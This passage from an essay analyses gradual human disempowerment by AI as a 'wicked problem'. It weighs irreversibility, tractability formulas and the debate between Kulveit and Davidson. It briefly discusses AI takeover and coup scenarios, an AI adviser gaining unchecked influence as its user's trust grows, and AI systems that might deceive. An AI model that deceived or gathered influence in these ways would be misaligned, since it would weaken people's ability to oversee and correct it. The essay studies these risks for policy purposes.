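The oversight rule is the easiest of the three to undo, but restoring it would be much harder than repealing it. A parliament could abolish it in a day, and the officials who had reviewed AI decisions would then retire or find other jobs. If the parliament changed its mind ten years later, it would have to train new reviewers. A planner who is unsure about such a rule therefore has a reason to keep it for now.

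A tax on AI use is also fairly reversible, although a finance ministry might resist losing the revenue. A permanent dividend is harder to withdraw. Davidson's scheme of compulsory investment would be harder still to reverse, because a government would have to confiscate people's property instead of just stopping a payment.

Rittel and Webber treated irreversibility as a danger because a planner might be wrong. In gradual disempowerment it can also be an advantage, because people who have lost their leverage can't defend a remedy that is easy to repeal. A planner might make the right to a dividend hard to abolish but keep the amount easy to change. That would reduce the harm from setting the wrong amount, though no legal design can guarantee that a future state will obey its own constitution.

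### Whether people can respond later

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks whether people could respond to the problem as it emerges. In an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, they might recognise the danger too late and face powerful opponents. Gradual disempowerment would give them time to see what was happening, and they would understand it much better than anyone can today. They could also use powerful AI to help, unless it was severely misaligned. In the extreme case, where everyone was losing everything, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it.

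Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". Protest is one such mechanism, and it would weaken if AI helped states to suppress unrest. They also argue that people may fail to recognise some of the harms in advance. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 point that choices made soon can determine whether a society enters a decline, even if the decline takes a very long time.

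The two sides disagree about whether later attempts to fix the problem would work better or worse than earlier ones. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose people have 20 years before the loss becomes permanent, and each attempt takes four years to design, carry out and evaluate. They can make five attempts, and if each has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent. If they take 12 years to recognise the problem, they have time for only two attempts, and the chance falls to 36 per cent.

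Davidson could say that better AI might double each later attempt's chance of success to 40 per cent, bringing the total back up to 64 per cent. Kulveit could say that weaker institutions might halve it to 10 per cent, for a total of 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, since people would learn from their failures, an advantage of early attempts that the formula leaves out.

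*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that, once researchers have a clearer concept of disempowerment, they might detect it before the worst effects by forecasting from past trends or by following the same cases over many years. But they would need comparison data collected before the decline began.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how correction could weaken even if an AI system can only give advice. The system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A check at launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but the potential harm may grow with the user's trust. A minister might question half of an AI adviser's recommendations in her first year and one in twenty by her fifth. If she then asked the adviser whether the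 government had become too dependent on AI, she would be relying on the habit of trust she was trying to assess.

Davidson also describes how AI might fail to help governments coordinate. In his attempt at the best case against his own view, two countries want their AI systems to verify that the other side will keep an agreement. Each system would have to inspect the other's code and training data, but neither country allows this for fear of leaks. He still guesses that coordination would not be too hard, partly because the few leading states and companies would deal with one another repeatedly.

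### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as a passive recipient of technology. People who lose their work or autonomy may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 and farm workers did when they destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did.

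Jedlička also expects a countermobilisation, in which employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who depend on AI for a living could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Countries may also diverge. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so either might slow or redirect AI in ways that the United States would not. He therefore thinks AI's path is likely to branch or even reverse, and doubts that it will lead every country to the same permanent loss.

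This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it would be permanent. Jedlička concedes that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that they will be as fortunate with AI, and that people could still lose control permanently.

Resistance also works best while institutions need the people resisting. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones remained rich and secure enough to survive the competition.

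In the comments under Davidson's post, Kulveit pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it spends them. Another commenter replied that British kings hadn't lost their power subtly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, his son regained the throne with more restrictions, and James II was overthrown after defying Parliament again. The Restoration shows that people can partly reverse a loss of power, at least for a time. But the royalists who restored the monarchy could raise money and soldiers, and people in a fully automated state might not be able to raise either.

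### What local trials can show

Arrhenius and Roussos answer the fifth criterion by citing Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who received the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for their field experiments on reducing poverty. In a typical field experiment, researchers introduce a policy in randomly chosen places and compare them with similar places that don't have it. Arrhenius and Roussos acknowledge that the results are difficult to apply to new populations.

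An oversight rule for public agencies is well suited to trial and error. A benefits agency with 40 offices could require human review in 20 of them and compare errors, delays and costs after two years. It could also ask staff in both groups to decide some claims without AI, to see whether reviewing had preserved their skills. A bad rule would harm some people by delaying their benefits, but the agency could still try again.

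The same rule is harder to test on competing firms. Suppose human review adds 5 per cent to a firm's costs. If only one firm in ten has to do it, that firm may lose many of its customers, but if all ten have to, their prices may rise by about 5 per cent while each keeps roughly the same share of the market. A trial at one firm would therefore make the rule look worse than it would be if applied to every firm. A tax on AI use has the same problem. One country could test whether companies reported their use honestly, but not how many would move abroad if most other countries had the same tax.

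A trial of the dividend could mislead in the other direction. A government could pay it in one town and learn whether people kept working, studied more or started businesses. But that government would still need workers and taxpayers, so the trial couldn't show whether a government would keep paying once it no longer needed the recipients, which is when they would depend on the dividend most.

Read strictly, the fifth criterion therefore applies to gradual disempowerment only when a remedy has to work across a whole society or comes after institutions have stopped needing people. Narrower remedies meet the criterion only loosely, because planners can learn about them by trial and error. Even a society-wide remedy may allow some learning if countries adopt it at different times and compare the results.

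Gradual disempowerment still differs greatly from street crime here. A city can keep replacing bad policing policies until it finds one that works better, but each failed attempt to preserve human influence uses up time during which people can still act. Rittel and Webber's wording only partly captures this difference, because it refers to the traces that remedies leave, and the difference comes from a possible permanent end state. The difference also depends on the loss of influence becoming irreversible, which nobody has established would happen.

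### The scientist's right to be wrong

Rittel and Webber based the tenth criterion on a contrast with science as the philosopher Karl Popper described it. For Popper, a scientist offers a hypothesis for others to refute. Nobody can prove it, but it gains support as it survives their attempts. If it fails, other scientists don't blame her, provided she followed the rules. A planner, by contrast, tries to improve people's lives rather than find the truth, and is liable for the consequences of her actions.

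Suppose an economist predicts that AI won't reduce wages, and a finance minister relies on the prediction and makes no preparations. If wages fall, the economist's mistake may help her colleagues build a better theory. The minister has made the same mistake, but people are poorer because of it.

The contrast between scientists and planners is less sharp than Rittel and Webber made it. Scientists answer for experiments that injure people, and planners can sometimes obtain a limited right to be wrong. If the benefits agency told the public that its program was a trial, with an end date and compensation for anyone harmed, people might forgive a disappointing result. This works only for remedies that planners can test on a small scale and withdraw, so they have the least room for error with remedies that need wide adoption.

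### Who answers for a loss that nobody chose

Rittel and Webber assumed that someone had decided to build the freeway, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone deciding it, simply because individuals and institutions followed their local incentives. The rural carriers that bought Huawei equipment are a small example. Each made a reasonable purchase, but Congress later spent $5 billion on removing the equipment, an outcome none of the carriers had chosen.

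Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. If 1,000 companies stopped using human reviewers, and 900 would have been enough to make the loss permanent, each company could truthfully say that keeping its own reviewers would not have prevented it. Laws can also have effects that nobody intended. Regulators trying to protect small savers made rules that kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in the leading AI companies, and so influenced who would own AI.

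Kulveit goes further and argues that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. A chief executive who insisted on keeping human staff might lose her job to someone who didn't. This partly excuses her, but she could still lobby for a rule that also bound her competitors, and a legislature could pass it. If Davidson is instead right that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, responsibility is much more concentrated than the phrase "nobody in charge" suggests. Whom people could fairly blame therefore depends on who really holds power, which Kulveit and Davidson dispute.

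Even where responsibility is clear, people may be unable to enforce it. A minister who introduces an oversight rule will hear about delayed benefit claims within months, but one who does nothing may have retired decades before the loss of human influence becomes obvious. By then, voters might have no effective way to hold anyone to account. Politicians therefore have more to fear from an unpopular remedy than from letting disempowerment continue. A government could reduce this imbalance by recording who approved each transfer of authority to AI and who has the power to reverse it.

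Gradual disempowerment meets the tenth criterion only on a loose reading. Mistakes would hurt people, and legislators who chose a remedy would be accountable for it in the usual ways. But the strict reading requires planners who are accountable for the consequences of their mistakes, and nobody is clearly accountable for letting disempowerment continue. The lack of a central authority makes the problem harder, but it belongs to the "super wicked" features rather than the original ten criteria. Street crime fits the tenth criterion better because voters can usually blame a mayor or a police chief when robberies rise.

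## What the fit implies for tractability

Tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. People use it when comparing causes, such as malaria and nuclear war, to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. A problem that nobody can finish solving doesn't necessarily score close to zero, because partial progress counts.

### The standard formula

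According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The formula is

$$\text{tractability} = \frac{\text{percentage of the problem solved}}{\text{percentage increase in resources}}.$$

If doubling the money spent on malaria (a 100 per cent increase) eliminated 10 per cent of the remaining disease, the tractability would be 0.1. The framework multiplies tractability by importance, which is the good done by solving each per cent of the problem, and by neglectedness, which is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

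80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls tractability "solvability" and measures it by how much of the remaining problem doubling the effort would solve. A problem scores 8 if doubling would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve a tenth, and two points less for each further factor of ten.

The tractability formula uses the share of a problem that has been solved, so it needs a definition of the whole problem. For malaria, the whole is every remaining case, and the work ends when there are none. Gradual disempowerment has no stopping rule, so nobody can say what solving all of it would mean. Even without a stopping rule, a count can show progress, as when a city reports that robberies fell by a tenth. But nobody has a comparable count of lost influence, so the share solved depends on what someone chooses to include.

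Suppose a programme teaches officials in every ministry to check AI decisions. It might solve half of the problem "officials no longer check AI", a twentieth of the problem "the state no longer needs its citizens", and almost none of "people are losing influence over their culture". 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better, and that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

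### Using the chance of permanent loss

A planner can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how much extra effort would reduce the chance of a permanent loss of influence. If that chance is $p_0$ with today's effort and $p_1$ with twice the effort, the share of the problem solved is

$$\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0}.$$

This substitute fits the original framework fairly well. 80,000 Hours already counts a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction in it, and it measures the scale of the largest problems partly by their effect on the risk of extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to another problem it calls wicked, controlling a large population of AI systems that are rapidly improving AI. It recommends several layers of safeguards to make a loss of control less likely, but does not treat them as "solutions" that remove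 all the risk.

The table gives invented estimates from two people who disagree about how likely the loss is.

| | Thinks loss is unlikely | Thinks loss is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of permanent loss with today's effort | 5% | 80% |
| Chance with twice the effort | 4.75% | 76% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 0.25 | 4 |
| Share of the problem solved | 5% | 5% |

Both people would give the problem a tractability of 0.05, or about 5.4 on the 80,000 Hours scale. They would still disagree about its importance, since the same work prevents 16 times as much risk on one view as on the other.

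The substitute also has faults. Nobody can observe either probability, so later events could hardly confirm or refute the resulting judgement. The substitute assigns no value to preventing a temporary loss, even one that lasted a generation. And someone who would welcome permanent rule by a benevolent AI wouldn't count every permanent loss as a failure. But the planner now only has to say whether more effort makes one particular outcome less likely, rather than what a finished solution would look like.

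More effort could also make that outcome more likely. A commenter on the forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* recalls that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, thought almost all the AI projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. Suppose that doubling the effort has an even chance of cutting the risk from 10 to 9 per cent or raising it to 11. The expected benefit is zero unless people can reverse the harmful results. If they could notice and undo four out of five, the expected risk would fall to 9.6 per cent, and the tractability would rise from 0 to 0.04.

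### From "wicked" to "not worth the effort"

80,000 Hours lists the belief that there are no good solutions among the reasons someone might give gradual disempowerment less priority, although it thinks more people should work on the problem. Calling the problem wicked can seem to support that belief, by an argument with three premises:

1. Gradual disempowerment is a wicked problem.
2. Wicked problems cannot be solved.
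3. Effort spent on a problem that cannot be solved is wasted.

The argument works only if "wicked" means the same thing throughout. Gradual disempowerment is wicked on a loose reading of the ten criteria, but so is street crime, which cities have reduced. On a strict reading it isn't wicked, because it meets the criteria about rival explanations and the right to be wrong only loosely. Someone who wanted to save the argument could drop the label and rely on the problem's lack of a stopping rule, which holds even on the strict reading and would be enough to show that nobody can finish the work.

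Whether this makes the problem unsolvable depends on what counts as solving it. Leech and colleagues read Rittel and Webber as coining "wicked problem" for social problems that are inherently unsolvable. They argue that the hard AI problems on their own list are not necessarily wicked, partly to leave open the possibility that people will solve some of them. Rittel and Webber wrote that social problems are never solved, and are at best "re-solved—over and over again". Governments re-solve the problem of setting tax rates in every budget, and some do it much better than others. Head similarly describes policy success as provisional and in need of regular review. People may therefore be able to reduce a wicked problem even if they can't solve it once and for all.

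Work on a problem can be worthwhile even if it never ends. A dentist never finishes looking after a patient's teeth, but the patient is still much better off for going. Suppose, for illustration, that steady work on disempowerment cuts the chance that people permanently lose their influence from 10 to 5 per cent in each decade. The chance that they still have it after 50 years then rises from 59 to 77 per cent.

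The comparison with taxes fails in one respect. A government that sets a bad tax rate can change it the next year, but people who have permanently lost their influence can't re-solve the problem. Society is therefore in a worse position than it is with taxes, because it has to prevent the loss every time. At a risk of 5 per cent a decade, the loss would still almost certainly happen eventually, after about 200 years on average instead of 100. The extra century would matter a great deal to the people living in it, and it would give them time to find an arrangement that lowered the risk further.

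### Problems that nobody knows how to start on

A better reason for neglect would be that nobody knows where to begin. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double. If each doubling achieves about as much as the last, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or roughly 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. The post argues that most problems people can solve in theory are easier than that. Its exceptions include problems that may be impossible and problems with no plan of attack. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no plan of attack.

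Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but people do know how to start working on it. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, one of Kulveit's co-authors lists projects ranging from studies of past shifts in power to simulations of whole societies of AI agents. He expects that a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and seven had arrived according to a later note on the post.

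Kulveit has guessed that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. Ten doublings would raise that number from ten to about 10,000. Anyone who thinks the problem is ten times less tractable than the baseline is therefore saying that 10,000 economists would have only about a one in ten chance of solving it. That could be true, but it is a strong claim about a problem so few people have tried to solve.

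The assumption that each doubling achieves about as much as the last is only a default for problems people know little about. Another commenter on the post gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Gradual disempowerment may have a similar threshold if the important remedies work only once all the large economies adopt them.

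The 80,000 Hours framework also usually includes only effort deliberately directed at a problem. Unions, courts and election officials already do a great deal to preserve human influence, mostly for other reasons, and doubling the handful of specialists would add little to that total. These are fair reasons to give the problem a low tractability score today, but they are unrelated to wickedness, and the score could rise if governments learned from early research what to fund.

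### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber wanted planners to keep working on wicked problems, using a "second generation" of systems analysis in which planning would be a process of argument. Participants would gradually form a shared picture of the problem and its solution by making judgements and exposing them to criticism. Experts would take part, but Rittel and Webber thought an expert was also a player in a political game, promoting a private idea of what is good.

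Suppose a government has to decide which benefit claims a person should handle. An analyst working alone might look for the division of labour that produces the fewest errors. Claimants might say they would accept a few more errors if someone could explain a refusal to them. Officials might object that they will lose their skills if they see only the hardest cases. Each objection changes the plan's goal, and the analyst could not have worked out either from the error rates.

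Argument has an extra advantage for this problem, because people who change a plan by arguing about it are using the influence the plan is meant to protect. But argument is slow, and many of the people affected live far from the countries that build AI or have not been born. If AI systems drafted every side's case and people merely forwarded the drafts, the argument would preserve little human influence.

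Rittel and Webber also called it "morally objectionable" for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame, to tame it prematurely, or to refuse to recognise that it is wicked. A proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* shows how easily this could happen. An assembly of citizens would deliberate and vote on policies, and developers would train AI systems to adopt the assembly's preferences and apply them to new cases, with regular updates. The assembly is close to what Rittel and Webber wanted. But if people stopped arguing between updates because the systems already had the answers, the developers would have turned an open dispute into a fixed target. Letting the assembly overrule the systems in particular cases would reduce this danger.

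Doing nothing is also a policy. Head lists seven ways that governments respond to wicked problems, starting with avoidance and denial. The others include technocratic problem-solving, collaboration with the people affected, and long-term coping and prevention. A government that cites wickedness as its reason for neglecting disempowerment is choosing avoidance, even if avoidance sounds more realistic than the alternatives.

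### Which criteria should change what people do

Irreversibility should change people's plans the most. It favours acting early and starting with steps that people can undo if they backfire. The main exception is a protection such as the right to a dividend, which should be hard to repeal. A temporary measure can still be worth taking. Kulveit's co-author thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term" as a defence against disempowerment but important in the short term.

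He also wants developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, which could lengthen the period in which a person working with AI outperforms AI alone. A commenter doubts that this would delay full automation by much, because the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general. That seems right for general-purpose models, but it is less convincing for specialised tools, such as software that shows a judge the evidence for each side without recommending a verdict.

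Other criteria should change how people organise the work. A government should fund a permanent office rather than a five-year project, because the problem has no stopping rule. It should also collect comparison data early, because there is no immediate test of whether a remedy has worked. People judge remedies by different values, so those affected need a real chance to change a plan before it takes effect. Success at too low a level can make the larger problem harder to solve, so planners should check whether each remedy would leave people with less leverage than before.

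The lack of a definitive formulation, by contrast, need not delay action. Someone who thinks the problem is concentrated ownership and someone who thinks it is the loss of implicit alignment can both support keeping staff who are able to work without AI. Planners also don't need a complete list of remedies before they adopt a good one. Although the problem is unique, they can still learn from what worked elsewhere, as long as institutions still need people.

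### The comparison with technical alignment

Many researchers think it is easier to make progress on technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) than on gradual disempowerment. One alignment researcher told Kulveit that he couldn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment. He wrote, "I don't know what to do about GD-type issues", but said he had many ideas about technical alignment. He admitted that this gave him an impulse to dismiss disempowerment so that he could justify continuing his own work.

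His decision to carry on with technical work may still have been right, since he thought it was going well and a person's skills affect how much good he can do on a problem. But his lack of ideas is weak evidence about what economists, lawyers or historians could do. He reached much the same conclusion, and suggested that others in AI safety consider working on disempowerment.

Technical alignment may not be solvable either, at least not once and for all. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) first asks what an AI system should be aligned to. Human values conflict and change, and AI systems may change the values people later judge them by. Even when developers agree on a precise target, they can't generally prove that a system will meet it. Großmann cites a result that no algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently general system has a given alignment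 property. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

Mathematical results of this kind concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment under all the conditions a system might encounter. Rittel and Webber mean something similar when they deny that social problems have final solutions. So if the lack of a final solution justified neglecting gradual disempowerment, it would also justify neglecting technical alignment, which few people who compare the two would accept.

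Work on single AI systems is still easier to learn from than work on institutions, which probably makes it more tractable for now. A researcher can test a better training method on a model within weeks, and other researchers can repeat the test, while someone who designs a better parliament may wait decades for the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly holds that developers can reasonably control today's individual systems, but that controlling a fast-changing population of them is a wicked problem.

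Finally, Großmann claims that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. He describes research on predictive policing, in which a program sends more officers to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program then sends even more officers. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. He also cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents, built from models trained to follow ethical principles, achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the group studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

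If he is right, progress on alignment and progress on disempowerment each make the other more valuable. People need both AI systems that follow instructions and institutions in which people still give those instructions. Some measures help with one problem but worsen the other. Kulveit's co-author guesses that putting all advanced AI development into one national laboratory would lower the risk of misalignment by reducing the pressure to race, but might make a coup more likely. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could delay measures that people already need.

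### Whether stronger AI could solve the problem

Another reason to leave disempowerment alone is that future AI might solve it. In 2022, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a very difficult problem that humanity might solve with 1,000 times the resources. In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. People should therefore hesitate to call a problem hopeless just because human experts have made little progress on it.

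Rittel and Webber used mathematics as their model of a tame field. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means and what would count as a proof. Parts of the disempowerment problem are tame in this way. Kulveit's co-author wants a formal theory, comparable to game theory, of how people and their institutions shape one another's goals. He thinks this part is very hard and that people may have to wait for early forms of general AI to work it out. AI that can prove famous conjectures might well help to build such a theory, but that would not settle how much influence each person ought to have.

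In *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, Levine (2026) traces wickedness to three difficulties: people lack knowledge, they disagree about values, and someone must have the standing to decide. A large enough model of society might reduce the lack of knowledge. ChatGPT told Levine that AI could not resolve wicked problems because it cannot legitimately choose whose values count, but he is less sure. He compares AI to a market or a body of law, which also combines countless human contributions into answers that no single person could produce. People already let such institutions settle questions of value, so he expects they will be able to ask AI as well.

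Levine worries that people will accept AI's answers because they are instant and cheap, and because people's own answers are not clearly better. They would then lose the value of making decisions for themselves. For most wicked problems, this loss would be a side effect of the solution, but for gradual disempowerment it could be the problem itself, since a society that kept its influence only by following AI's instructions would have little influence left.

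Rittel and Webber described something like this in 1973, an ideal planning system that would continuously search for goals, forecast events, simulate strategies and correct its own errors. They thought nobody could build one, and they questioned whether it would even be desirable. AI has made such a system look much more feasible, but whether it would be desirable is still an open question.

Taking advice isn't always a loss of influence, as long as people remain free to reject it. Kulveit concedes that the retort about humans obeying AI to stay in control is a straw man, and that disempowerment may be another problem that better thinking can solve. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* also quotes an optimistic argument that people could ask AI systems to predict disempowerment and explain how to prevent it, if the systems are not deceiving anyone. The person who made that argument still thought people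 might fail to take the necessary steps.

Kulveit's main reply to those who would leave the problem to future AI is that they tend to imagine an AI that faithfully represents them personally, as if they ran it themselves. On the current path, its builder is more likely to be a powerful company or government that already needs people less. Society would have to move a great deal of power from large institutions to individuals before each person could have a faithful superintelligent adviser, and that shift is much of what the adviser was supposed to help with.

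Future AI could still be useful despite this, because some institutions might still want to help. But a remedy helps only if people can adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that future AI has an 80 per cent chance of finding a remedy, and that people would then have a 50 per cent chance of being able to adopt it. The chance of success is 40 per cent. Better AI that found a remedy 90 per cent of the time would raise this to 45 per cent. With the original AI, work done now to preserve people's ability to act, such as keeping trained staff and the legal power to reverse delegation, might raise the chance of adoption to 70 per cent, and the chance of success to 56 per cent.
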